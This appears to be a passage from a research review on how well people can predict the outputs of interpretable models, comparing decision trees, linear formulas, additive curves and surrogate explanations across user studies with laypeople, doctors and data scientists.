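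Research on function learning suggests that people will probably find it natural for each percentage point of debt to have the same effect in the lender's formula. Research on category learning casts doubt on whether they will find it as natural to add the effect of debt to the effect of late payments. The function-learning review by Busemeyer and colleagues can't resolve that doubt, because it covers only experiments with one input.

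Memory probably matters as well. With four or eight items, a person can memorize each one and ignore the rule, so the rule's form makes little difference. This isn't practical with 50 bar lengths. *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) argues that most earlier studies used few items and categories that were hard to tell apart. Its results suggest that linear separability may matter more when there are more items and clearer categories. Most models that people have to predict in practice have far more than eight possible inputs, so the larger experiments are a better guide on this point.

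The number of relevant features explains some of the results but not the one with the arms. There, the non-linear rule was easier even though it used two arms and the linear rule used only one. It was easier because people had a concept that combined the two arms into a single visible fact. If that is right, a developer who wants to tell how hard a rule will be needs to know what her users notice, as well as how many inputs the rule has and whether it is linear.

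### Learning from examples and reading a formula

All of these people had to work out a hidden rule, so their scores don't separate the three steps described earlier: representing the rule, identifying it and computing its output. Someone with a printed formula doesn't have to identify the rule, so her difficulties may be quite different. For example, people learn a falling line more slowly than a rising one, but they may have no trouble using a card that says "subtract 2 points for each percentage point of debt".

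The reverse can also happen. A student who sees at once that two arms are level might not recognise the same rule written as 4(a + b − 2ab) − 2. She would predict the model well from examples but poorly from its formula, so a developer who tested her with only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether she could simulate the model.

Scores on new inputs can also underestimate what a person has learned. *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (2021) argues this about function learning. For instance, a person may know that a quantity grows faster and faster and still guess the next value too low. She has the right kind of rule but can't produce accurate numbers from it.

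The experiments apply most directly to people who never see the formula, like the applicant who compares notes with her friends. But she has less to learn from than the participants, who got dozens or hundreds of examples with immediate feedback. A borrower may get a handful of decisions in several years, and the lender may change the model in between. León-Villagrá and Lucas (2019), in *Generalizing Functions in Sparse Domains*, propose that people who have learned several related functions learn what type to expect, and rely on this when later examples are scarce. If so, a borrower who has dealt with several lenders will expect the next one to score her in the same way, and two or three decisions will give her little chance to find out if it doesn't.

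## Whether linear models and rules help people predict outputs

Most of the people in those experiments had to infer a hidden rule from examples. In other studies, researchers give people a model, or a simplified copy of it, and count how often they predict its output correctly. Few of these studies compare one kind of model with another. The largest found that decision trees were easier to predict than linear formulas. A more detailed one from 2026 found that which kind is easier depends on the data and on whether people can still see the explanation.

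### Working out outputs by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three units in its middle layer. They trained the models on invented data with two to five inputs, labelled only with letters so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. Participants worked out a model's yes-or-no output for one set of inputs, then its output after a small change to one of the numbers. Guessing would be right half the time on each question. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a check of basic addition and said they had really tried.

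| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did best with trees on both questions. They did better with logistic regression than with the network after the change, but on the first input the difference was only four percentage points. That difference is borderline significant by itself and far from significant once Slack and colleagues correct for the 28 tests they considered.

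All these percentages include lucky guesses. If everyone either worked out the answer or guessed, about 54% worked it out on the first input for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the network. By that estimate, most people couldn't calculate a linear formula with at most five variables, even with a worksheet that spelled out each step.

The worksheet made the formula harder to use than necessary. Its instructions were to multiply each input by its weight, add up the results, add a constant, and then calculate 1 ÷ (1 + 2.7^(−total)), using a search engine if necessary. The answer was "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. This happens exactly when the total is at least zero, so people could have skipped the last calculation.

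The network's worksheet repeated the same layout for each unit, which Slack and colleagues suggest may be why people did about equally well with the two worksheets at first. The tree was a diagram that people could follow without arithmetic. The experiment therefore compares presentation formats as much as model structures.

Participants answered the second question correctly less often with the linear model than with the tree, although linearity should have helped most there. They could still see their first calculation, so they needed only one multiplication and one addition or subtraction to update the total. Presumably some had got the first total wrong and so were adjusting the wrong number.

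### Counting the steps

Slack and colleagues also tested whether the number of steps in a calculation predicts how hard it is for people. They ran each model on each input and counted the operations, including arithmetic and yes-or-no checks. At each fork in a tree, their program performs three operations: looking up a value, checking whether it has reached a leaf and choosing a branch. It performs two more at the leaf, so an answer five forks down takes 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 operations, and one ten forks down takes 32.

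People took longer as the count rose, and some needed more than half an hour for a neural network. They also made more mistakes with trees as the count rose, but accuracy showed no clear trend with logistic regression or neural networks. Slack and colleagues point out that the counts varied less within these two model types, and that some people may not have understood the worksheets at all, which would hide any effect of the count.

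The operation counts for logistic regression and for networks didn't overlap either, so the study can't separate the effect of model type from the effect of length. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but they never tried a tree or a linear formula that long.

The count also gives a multiplication such as −218 × 0.2 the same weight as checking which of two numbers is larger. This is fine for comparing a short tree with a long one, but it works poorly for comparing a tree with a weighted sum, because most people find the multiplication much harder than checking which number is larger.

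### How people use rules and weights

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied how people use each kind of explanation and how often they are right. They trained one neural network to judge the quality of wines and another to judge whether mushrooms are edible, each from six measurements. They fitted two surrogate models to each network, a decision tree ("rules") and a logistic regression ("weights"). Participants saw the outputs only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about wine or mushrooms was little help.

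The tree appeared as a flowchart, and the weights in a table that listed each measurement, its value, a bar showing how high that value was, and the weight to multiply it by. A total above zero meant Type 2.

In the first study, 24 students thought aloud as they predicted the networks' outputs. When they used the flowchart, they followed its path from the top. One student saw that a wine's alcohol was above the cut-off of 11, its vinegar taint was below 0.56 and its sulphates were above 0.5, and concluded that the wine was Type 2.

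The students used the weights in two ways. Some multiplied and added, but they usually rounded the numbers, focused on the largest contributions and stopped when the sign of the total seemed clear. This worked badly when the total was close to zero. Others did no arithmetic, but remembered which way each measurement pushed the output and checked the bars for unusually high or low values. For example, a wine with a lot of alcohol and little vinegar taint was probably Type 2. Lipton would not count this as simulation because it skips the calculation, but it often gives the right output.

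The students also tried to flip the network's output by changing one measurement, the original form of counterfactual simulation. One student had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 on a mushroom's height, so he divided 290 by 90, got a little over 3, and reduced the height by 4. Others picked the measurement that seemed most influential and moved it until they felt the output would flip. With the flowchart, some moved a measurement across the first cut-off and others across the last one on the path. With either explanation, some repeated a change they had made before, whether or not it suited the new case.

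People may not have come up with all of these methods themselves. The tutorial on weights suggested focusing on the measurements with large contributions and checking whether their bars were very high or low, which is similar to the method that avoids sums.

### How often people predicted the networks correctly

Rawshan and colleagues then tested 340 people online, after excluding 300 who failed questions about how the explanations worked. One group saw rules, another saw weights, and a third saw one or the other at random on each trial. Each participant made 40 forward predictions and tried 40 times to flip an output, for more than 27,000 trials. Participants saw the explanation on some trials but not on others. After each forward prediction, they saw the network's actual output.

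The researchers report only differences with p below 0.005. Three differences between rules and weights met that standard:

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the output for wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Flip the output for wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

In forward simulation, rules had an advantage on mushrooms and weights had one on wine, but each advantage appeared in only one viewing condition. With the explanation visible, people using rules did about as well on wine as on mushrooms (74.8%), and weights had no significant advantage over rules on wine.

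When the rules were hidden, people's accuracy fell to 63.9% on both datasets, from 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. To follow a tree from memory, a person has to remember which measurement comes first, its cut-off, and which question comes next on each side. One wrong cut-off can lead to the wrong branch, as it did for a student who used 0.56 instead of 0.72. With a linear model, someone who has forgotten every weight may still remember that alcohol counts towards Type 2 wine.

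Rawshan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the advantage of rules on mushrooms: the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, and the relationships in the mushroom data were less linear. The second reason is less convincing than it sounds, because the researchers chose the test cases so that each surrogate matched its network on 90% of them, so anyone who followed either surrogate perfectly would have scored 90%. Nonlinearity could still matter if people were also learning about the network from the feedback, since they might then find its behaviour harder to learn on mushrooms.

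Longer explanations made no significant difference. Some participants saw trees with two levels of questions and others saw three levels, while some saw three weights and others saw six. All of these explanations are short, so the result is weak evidence about a tree with twenty levels or a formula with forty terms.

### Errors that come from the surrogate

Because the rules and weights only imitated the networks, some wrong predictions were not the participants' fault. Suppose a person gets the surrogate's output right with probability q, and her mistakes are unrelated to the surrogate's. There are only two possible outputs, so she matches the network when she and the surrogate are both right, and also when her mistake happens to cancel the surrogate's:

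accuracy = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

A score of 78.7% then means she followed the surrogate correctly about 86% of the time, and a score of 65.6% means about 70%. These are rough estimates, because people who learned from the feedback may have corrected some of the surrogate's errors on purpose.

Rawshan and colleagues don't report how often people matched the surrogate. They call that comparison redundant because they had fixed the surrogate's accuracy at 90%. But someone who matches the network on 80% of cases could match the surrogate on anywhere from 70% to 90%. Reporting both scores would have helped separate people's mistakes in using an explanation from mistakes in the explanation itself.

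The problem is worse when people try to flip an output. They were told to change a measurement as little as possible, so a good answer lands just past the surrogate's cut-off, but the network's cut-off may be different. Suppose the tree calls a wine Type 2 if its alcohol is above 11, but for this wine the network changes its output at 10.5. Someone who lowers the alcohol from 11.2 to 10.9 has used the tree correctly and still fails. The 90% match doesn't prevent this, because it applied to the original cases and not to edited ones.

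People shown the rules made smaller changes than people shown the weights, probably because they were aiming at exact cut-offs. Their 26.8% score on wine may therefore be due as much to badly placed cut-offs as to poor understanding.

Flipping an output was harder than predicting one, as Rawshan and colleagues expected, but the raw scores exaggerate the difference. A guess between two outputs is right half the time, while a random change to one measurement may well leave the output unchanged. However, people did the flipping task after 40 rounds of practice at prediction, so it might have been harder still if they had started with it.

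### What the simulated participants add

Everything so far comes from people. Rawshan and colleagues also built a cognitive model called CoXAM, a program that simulates a person using these explanations. It can forget a weight or a cut-off, and is more likely to remember one that it has used often or recently. It chooses among the students' strategies by weighing accuracy against time:

value of a strategy = chance of success − cost per second × expected time

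The researchers fitted the program's settings to each participant's answers. Across 12 combinations of data, explanation and visibility, its forward accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 and was typically within about 2 percentage points of theirs. For flipping outputs, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 points. These comparisons use the same participants, so they don't show how well the program would predict anyone new.

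The simulations suggest why the best way to use weights might vary. On wine, judging by the bars gave 73.3% accuracy, while approximate sums gave 48.1%, which is no better than guessing. On mushrooms, approximate sums gave 62.7% and the bars gave 52.8%. Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the numbers people had to combine. If they are right, the same linear structure can be easy or hard to use depending on the units of its inputs.

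The program's results also support the suspicion about cut-offs. When the program moved a measurement across a cut-off in the visible wine tree, it flipped the tree's output 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. Nobody recorded which strategy each of the 340 people used, so the program is only a plausible model of how they chose.

### Earlier comparisons of rules and linear explanations

Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. Hase and Bansal included both kinds of explanation, LIME and Anchor, in their tests on film reviews and income records. LIME fits a small linear formula to the model's behaviour around a single case. Anchor finds a rule that almost guarantees the same output wherever it applies.

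LIME raised students' accuracy on income records by 11.25 percentage points (p = 0.014), and Anchor raised it by 5.01 (p = 0.234). Neither raised it by as much as 2 points on film reviews. The income result doesn't show that linear explanations work better than rules, because each estimate had a margin of error of almost 9 points. When students saw LIME together with Anchor and two other kinds of explanation, their accuracy on income records rose by only 0.33 points.

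Memory probably affected these results too. In the forward test, students studied 16 explained cases and then had to predict new ones without looking back, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned.

Anchor's developers reached the opposite conclusion in 2018. According to Rawshan and colleagues, people using Anchor's rules made more precise predictions with less effort on some forward tasks, but they didn't have to predict every case. If a rule covers three cases out of ten, someone who answers only those three can get a perfect score, while someone with a linear explanation may try all ten and get several wrong. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time so that explanations with narrow coverage wouldn't have this advantage. The two studies may disagree largely because they scored people differently.

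*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can simulate a linear model of text. The model classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake by adding up a weight for each word, and was right 87.8% of the time. People are right only about 60% of the time, so they bring few useful expectations to the task. The study had 173 participants, about 25 in each group. During training, one group saw the words highlighted according to their weights and another saw no explanation. Both could edit the reviews and watch the model's output change.

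Seeing the weights barely helped people predict the model's output. Those who had seen them were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who hadn't. When editing a new review to make the model less confident, people who had seen the weights lowered its confidence by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the others. That difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0 points.

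The clearest benefit came from explaining a neural network with a linear model. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, a language network they had adapted to the same task. They highlighted the linear model's word weights and listed the 20 strongest words for each answer. People who had seen these explanations lowered the network's confidence by 23.6 points in the test, compared with 9.2 points for people who had not. But they were no better at predicting the network's output (55.7% against 57.1%).

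This pattern makes sense for a weighted sum. A person can push the output in one direction if she knows a few words with large weights, but she has to combine the effects of every word in the review to predict the output. Having more terms also makes prediction harder when the inputs aren't words. Arora and colleagues mention a study of property prices in which people could simulate a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight.

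### Curves and split formulas

With an additive model, people have to read a curve for each input's effect instead of a single weight. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) ranked three ways of showing these effects. A few straight-line effects drawn as bars took the least mental effort but were the least accurate, while a full set of curves was the most accurate but took the most effort. The paper's own method combines bars and simplified curves to get most of the accuracy with less effort.

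According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, the method gradually straightens each curve, replaces any that become straight with a bar, and removes any that become flat. The researchers tested the charts with 400 people in two studies. However, the accuracy in their ranking is that of the charts, not of people's predictions, so people may not predict best from the most accurate chart.

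Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, kept the explanations linear but allowed more than one formula. Their 160 participants predicted a nonlinear model's estimates of house prices. One group saw the same formula for every house. A second saw one formula for typical houses and another for unusual ones. A third saw the formula for typical houses and a list of what changes for unusual ones. For example, each bathroom might add $17,000 to the price of a typical house, and a further $51,000 if the house is large. A fourth group saw a different formula for each house.

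The single formula was quick to use but led to the worst predictions. When the explanation was hidden, people who had trained on the single formula were off by $270,100 on average, compared with $172,600 for the other groups. When the explanation was visible, they were off by $145,100 and the others by $66,000. The average house cost about $590,000. People using the typical-plus-changes version predicted as well as those using the two separate formulas, and took about 47 seconds per prediction instead of 56.

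Bo and colleagues blame the single formula's poor fit to the model, which explains why it misled people who could see it. But people also had trouble remembering the formula. When people had to predict the formula's own output, those with a single formula or one for each house were off by $231,600, compared with $134,200 for the other two groups. Bo and colleagues had expected the single formula to do best here because it had the fewest numbers to learn. Perhaps people found it hard to learn a formula that repeatedly differed from the model's prices.

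### The missing test of monotonicity

Monotonicity is the structural property with the least evidence from people. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that it lets a person reason about one input without thinking about the others, but they tested their network on standard datasets, not on users. *Interpretable Set Functions* (2018) makes a similar argument, with the example that a better customer review can never lower a product's predicted sales in a monotone model. The example is correct, but it isn't evidence of how often people use this property.

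Nobody seems to have varied only monotonicity in a model whose outputs people had to predict. The function-learning experiments compare rising curves with U-shaped ones, but participants were inferring a hidden curve, and the curves also differed in other ways.

A cleaner test would be easy to build with two decision trees that set a credit limit. Both check whether a borrower's debt ratio is below 20% and, if not, whether it is below 40%. As debt rises, the first tree gives limits of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, while the second gives $2,000, $3,000 and $1,000. The trees take the same steps to follow, but only the first is monotone. To stop people from relying on what they know about debt, the experimenter could call the input "reading A".

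People should do about equally well on both versions when they can see the tree. If monotonicity helps, the difference should appear when the tree is hidden, or when people have to say which way the limit moves as the reading rises. Such a test would also show whether people can tell that a model is monotone without being told.

### Structure, layout, length and arithmetic

None of these studies isolates the effect of the model's structure. In the two largest, the tree was shown as a diagram and the linear model as a table or worksheet full of decimals. An experimenter could separate structure from layout by writing the tree as sentences, or by giving people the running total of the weighted sum so that they only had to check its sign. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the advantage of visible trees would remain without the difference in layout.

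Some of that advantage comes from the structure. With six measurements, a tree with three levels of questions takes three comparisons, while a weighted sum takes six multiplications plus the additions. Better layout could reduce this gap, but a person working by hand would still have more to do with the weighted sum.

The layout can't explain why hiding the explanation hurt people who used rules but not people who used weights, since each group had the same display throughout training. This difference is the best evidence in these studies for an effect of structure. People can easily forget the details that a branching rule depends on, but they keep a rough idea of which inputs raise or lower the output of a linear one. A doctor might therefore do better with a tree when there is a chart on the wall, and with weights when working from memory.

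The poor scores for logistic regression are also weak evidence against the scorecards that Rudin recommends. Her apnoea score requires only a short sum of small whole numbers, whereas Slack and colleagues asked people to multiply three-digit inputs by weights such as −0.26. People who fail at that multiplication might well manage the sum.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact*, gave participants no arithmetic to do. They showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without revealing how the algorithm worked, and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. Everyone saw the same kind of feed, but some algorithms that only counted certain words were hard to predict, while some that used a large language model were easy.

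By their account, people can predict an algorithm when the concept it uses comes readily to mind, forms a single idea, and means the same to them as it does in the algorithm. The last condition nearly guarantees the result, because someone who applies a concept exactly as the algorithm does will predict its output. The first condition is more informative, because even a simple algorithm can fail it. An algorithm that ranks political posts by their number of first-person pronouns is about as simple as a model can be, but a reader thinking about the politics may never notice the pronouns.

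## How experts and novices differ in the structures they can follow

Most of the people in those studies were students or volunteers recruited online, but many real models have specialists among their users, such as doctors and credit analysts. Whether specialists can follow more complicated structures depends on what they specialise in. A person can have any one of the following kinds of expertise without the others. A cardiologist knows the domain, the subject that the model makes predictions about. A data scientist knows how learned models work. An accountant may know neither, but is at ease with numbers and graphs.

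Each kind of expertise might help a user follow structures she couldn't follow before, or know whether increasing an input should raise or lower the output. Or it might only make her more confident in her answers.

### Knowing which way an effect should go

Knowing a domain often means knowing the direction of an effect, for instance that survival falls as a cancer advances. *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich, 2012) gives a learning program such directions so that it has fewer hypotheses to choose from when examples are scarce. The same knowledge should help a person. There are 256 possible yes-or-no rules for three yes-or-no inputs. Someone who knows only that each input, if it has any effect, always pushes the answer in the same direction has 104 rules left to consider. Knowing which direction that is for each input reduces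 these to the 20 counted earlier.

A doctor who meets a new model of three risk factors can at first predict it much better than a data scientist who has never heard of them, provided the model agrees with medical knowledge. Suppose the doctor is 95% sure that a factor raises the predicted risk, while the data scientist thinks either direction equally likely. If they see examples that are ten times more probable if the factor raises the risk, then by Bayes' rule the doctor becomes 99.5% sure that it does and the data scientist 91%. If the examples instead favor the opposite direction just as strongly, the data scientist becomes 91% sure that the factor lowers the risk, but the doctor only 34%.

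Experts can also know when the obvious guess about whether a condition raises or lowers risk is wrong. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which AIDS appeared to be one of the safer conditions. Doctors told the researchers that this was probably correct, because AIDS is relatively treatable and among the less dangerous reasons for being in intensive care. A layperson probably thinks of AIDS as dangerous compared with being healthy, but the model compares these patients with others in intensive care. The pneumonia model's lower risk for asthmatics was just as surprising, but it came from how hospitals had treated them, a difference nobody could see by looking at the models.

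### Refusing a rule that is easy to follow

Experts sometimes reject a model that they could easily simulate. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) trained a program to write short lists of rules for spotting early dementia, using patients' ages, years of education and answers on two standard memory tests. The first rule in one list classed a patient as normal if she had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

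A 70-year-old with eight years of education who knows the date fits none of the rules on that list, so the list classes her as impaired. If she forgot both the date and the street, it would class her as normal. Any neurologist would object to these results, even though anyone can work them out in a few seconds.

Pazzani and colleagues then added constraints that stopped the program from using a fact in the wrong direction. Accuracy barely changed, averaging 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them over 50 trials. When they deliberately reversed all the directions, accuracy fell to 88.1%. They suggest that the original violations came partly from chance patterns in small groups of patients. Several facts were also often about equally informative, so the program could replace a fact that violated the constraints with one that satisfied them.

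Two neurologists saw 16 lists of each kind in random order and rated their willingness to use each one for screening from 0 to 10. The first, who had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, gave the unconstrained lists an average of 3.25 and the constrained ones 5.56. The second, who had no connection to the project, gave them 0.25 and 2.38. Willingness was more closely related to the number of violations (absolute correlations of 0.43 and 0.62) than to the number of conditions in a list (0.21 and 0.02). But all the lists were short, averaging between four and five conditions, so the study had little chance of finding an effect of length.

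Even the constrained lists did badly with the independent neurologist. The example Pazzani and colleagues print may show why. It classes anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, regardless of how many mistakes they make on the tests. That rule fits every expected direction, since it never treats more education as a sign of dementia, but it would miss dementia in anyone with that much education.

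*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001) extended the comparison to a second medical problem, the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them. The problem persists with newer methods. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) notes that a modern model may predict better survival at a later stage of cancer, all else being equal, and uses a survey of clinical knowledge to constrain a prostate cancer model.

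All of this evidence is about acceptance, since the neurologists never had to predict what a list would output. The two kinds of list had the same format and nearly the same length, so they were probably about equally easy to apply on paper. Nobody tested neurologists working from memory, but they might do worse with the unconstrained list because they could easily misremember "doesn't know the date" as a sign of impairment.

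When two models are equally accurate, an expert can insist on the one that makes medical sense without losing accuracy. Insisting on it can reduce accuracy when the surprising direction of an effect is real, as it seems to be for AIDS in intensive care. Pazzani and colleagues say that violations of medical expectations could be tolerated when accuracy requires them, and might even lead to new discoveries.

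### Doctors reading curves

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested whether doctors can read a model's structure correctly, regardless of their opinion of it. The researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care by adding up values from 34 curves, each for one input, and 34 heat maps, each for a pair of inputs. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital watched a ten-minute video about such models and then studied four of the curves and four of the heat maps. Half of these eight graphs agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

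The doctors read values off the graphs correctly 91% of the time. They also judged statements about the graphs' shapes, such as whether 35 breaths a minute carried a lower risk than 30, and were right 83% of the time. Guessing would get 50% right, so a score of 83% would be expected if they knew the answer about two-thirds of the time and guessed the rest.

The doctors did about as well on the graphs that contradicted medical knowledge as on the others. Their expectations apparently didn't stop them from seeing what a graph showed when it was in front of them. Their mistakes in reading values came mostly from rounding or from reading the neighbouring bar, which are graph-reading errors unrelated to medicine. Several wrote that straight lines were easy to interpret and jagged curves were hard, as a layperson might.

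The doctors barely agreed on which graphs belonged in the model, scoring 0.01 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Hegselmann and colleagues think this is because some doctors wanted only graphs that matched their medical knowledge, while others would include most graphs and treat the model's output with caution. Whether experts approve a model's structure may therefore depend on which experts the developer asks.

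In the same study, doctors with a research background were the most certain that they understood the graphs, but medical specialists judged more of the statements correctly (89% compared with 82%). Residents (doctors still training in a specialty) judged 78% correctly. Each group had only four doctors, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The study had no comparison group without medical training, so it can't show that knowing medicine helped anyone read the graphs. The doctors also didn't simulate the whole model. Doing that for one patient would require reading 68 graphs, adding up the values and converting the total into a probability.

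### Data scientists reading their own tools

People who build models for a living should have a wide hypothesis space if any group does. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 of them at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Each used one of two tools. One plotted the curves of an additive model, and the other, SHAP, divided credit for a more complicated model's predictions among its inputs.

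Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something was wrong with the spike. One participant who missed it wrote that the reason was unclear but that the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

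A survey of 197 data scientists had similar results. Participants saw plots with an axis showing how much an input contributed to the prediction. Only 5.6% accurately described this axis on the plots for a single person, and 1.9% on the plots for a single input. About half didn't understand it at all, and often mistook it for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group.

Someone who makes that mistake can still tell from a plot which input matters most, but she can't add the contributions to get the output. She may well understand additive models, and even have built some, without recognising that this plot shows one. So understanding a kind of structure in general doesn't guarantee that someone can follow a particular display of it.

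Data scientists who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, answered more of the multiple-choice questions about the plots correctly. They were also less convinced that the model was reasonable (a correlation of −0.27) and less willing to deploy it. Kaur and colleagues hadn't planned these analyses, and there were exceptions. A participant with two months' experience was worried by the spike in age, while one with four years' experience saw no warning signs in plots whose labels the researchers had scrambled.

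About half the sample saw scrambled plots, which showed the least important inputs as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others but were about as willing to deploy it. Everyone knows something about what makes people rich, so they knew enough to object to the plots, but most apparently didn't use that knowledge.

### Quiz players with a computer teammate

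Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, compared experts and novices directly. They used a quiz game in which each question appears one word at a time, with the hardest clues first. A player can interrupt at any point to answer, gaining ten points for a correct answer and losing five for a wrong one. Every player had help from the same linear model, which found the most similar old question or Wikipedia page and suggested the corresponding answer. Players sometimes saw the model's top guesses with scores, the words it had matched, or the passages it had found.

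The analysis covered 30 experts, who were quiz enthusiasts and answered 1,983 questions, and 30 novices, who were online workers and answered 600. Without the model's help, the novices waited much longer than the experts before answering. With it, they answered at about the same point as the experts but were right less often. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the model too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions.

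Experts also benefited more than novices from seeing the matched words and the passages together, perhaps because they already knew much of what they were reading and could take in more at once. But they sometimes rejected correct suggestions. When the model suggested Copernicus, three experts gave a different answer, possibly because the supporting passage contained a confusing "not".

The experts competed against each other and the novices played alone, so the difference in caution may come partly from the setting. The players also had to answer the questions, not predict what the model would suggest. An expert who knows who wrote a book can overrule a wrong suggestion without knowing why the model got it wrong. That knowledge is useful, but it isn't evidence that she can follow a more complicated structure.

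### Gist and verbatim detail

A psychological theory helps explain why experts might do well without following every step. Broniatowski (2021) applies it to machine learning in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the theory, people store information in two forms at the same time, a verbatim form that keeps the exact detail (a 6.1342% chance of rain) and a gist that keeps the meaning that matters for a decision ("essentially no chance of rain").

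Broniatowski distinguishes explanation from interpretation, which computer scientists often treat as synonyms. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation is what the output means for a person's purposes. If a car's warning light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's program detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the driver's interpretation is that she needs a mechanic.

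Expertise changes the gist a person can extract. A beachgoer who sees a low chance of rain packs for the beach, while a meteorologist who also understands the model may recognise an approaching cold front from its coefficients and make other plans. Broniatowski argues that experts prefer to rely on such meaningful interpretations, and that designers should tailor a system's output to different users because people also differ in how able and willing they are to get meaning from technical detail.

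This implies that the form of a simulatability test matters. A loan officer with a good gist ("heavy debt and a late payment, so just short") can predict that the lender in the first section will refuse the loan without working out that the score is 540. She would pass a test on the decision but fail one on the score. An expert who loses track partway through a long formula may still predict most of its decisions.

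A gist also omits details, and part of the gist comes from the expert's background knowledge rather than the model. A doctor who reduces the stroke list to "more problems, more risk" will usually be right, but she will be wrong about a patient whose blocked artery slightly lowers the listed risk, and she has less reason than a novice to check.

### People who extend a rule and people who recall a similar case

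Some differences between people have no obvious connection to these kinds of expertise. *Function estimation* (Little, Shiffrin and Laham, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people learned a U-shaped or similar curve from examples, then predicted outputs beyond the range they had seen. Some people, known as rule learners, continued the curve. Others, known as exemplar learners, gave roughly the output of the nearest example they remembered. The tendency seems stable, since it also predicts whether a person relies on rules or remembered examples when sorting items into categories.

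Suppose two applicants have learned that the lender gives a score of 560 at a debt ratio of 30%, 540 at 40% and 520 at 50%, with everything else equal. The rule learner subtracts 2 points for each percentage point of debt, while the exemplar learner gives the score of the closest case they remember. At 42%, the rule learner predicts 536 and the exemplar learner predicts 540, so a test using cases close to those they learned would barely distinguish them. At 80%, the rule learner predicts 460, which is correct, and the exemplar learner predicts 520. The exemplar learner would have been right if the lender had stopped deducting points above 50%.

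This also complicates the general findings about how people learn functions, because an average over both groups may not describe anyone in either group. It also means that linearity helps some people more than others. A rule learner can use a straight line to predict cases far from any she has seen, but an exemplar learner, who relies on the nearest case, benefits little from it.

Little and colleagues found a related difference in a task that didn't rely on memory. They asked about 170 psychology students, with varying backgrounds in mathematics, to look at 24 scatter plots and draw the function they thought had produced the points. Some students drew smooth curves through the overall trend, while others drew lines that followed the local ups and downs. If a model followed a simple trend but its examples were noisy, the second group would carry the noise into their predictions. The researchers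 expected mathematical knowledge to matter, but the difference in drawing style isn't by itself a measure of skill. It does suggest that two people may form different mental models from the same graph.

### Whether a researcher's hypothesis space contains a student's

In the XOR example, the researcher can consider everything the student can, plus one more term. This is a reasonable picture of formal training, since someone who learns about interactions can still reason about additive effects. The survey of data scientists fits the idea that experience with machine learning helps people read models.

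Experts in different fields can have hypothesis spaces that overlap without either containing the other. A data scientist can represent an interaction between two inputs but may not know how to interpret a patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures level of consciousness. An anaesthetist can interpret that score at a glance but may never have thought of risk in log-odds. A model that combines both kinds of concept may be hard for each of them to follow, for different reasons.

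Domain knowledge can also narrow the set of models a person takes seriously. A neurologist could imagine a rule that treats forgetting the date as a sign of health, but she would hardly consider it unless someone showed it to her. A novice with no expectations might find it sooner. If expertise is a matter of how much weight a person gives each hypothesis, as the psychology of function learning suggests, an expert and a novice could have the same hypothesis space and still make very different predictions.

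Experts and novices may also want to predict different things. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach point out that a borrower who was refused a loan wants a counterfactual explanation (what would have changed the decision), which is less useful to a data scientist looking for a bug.

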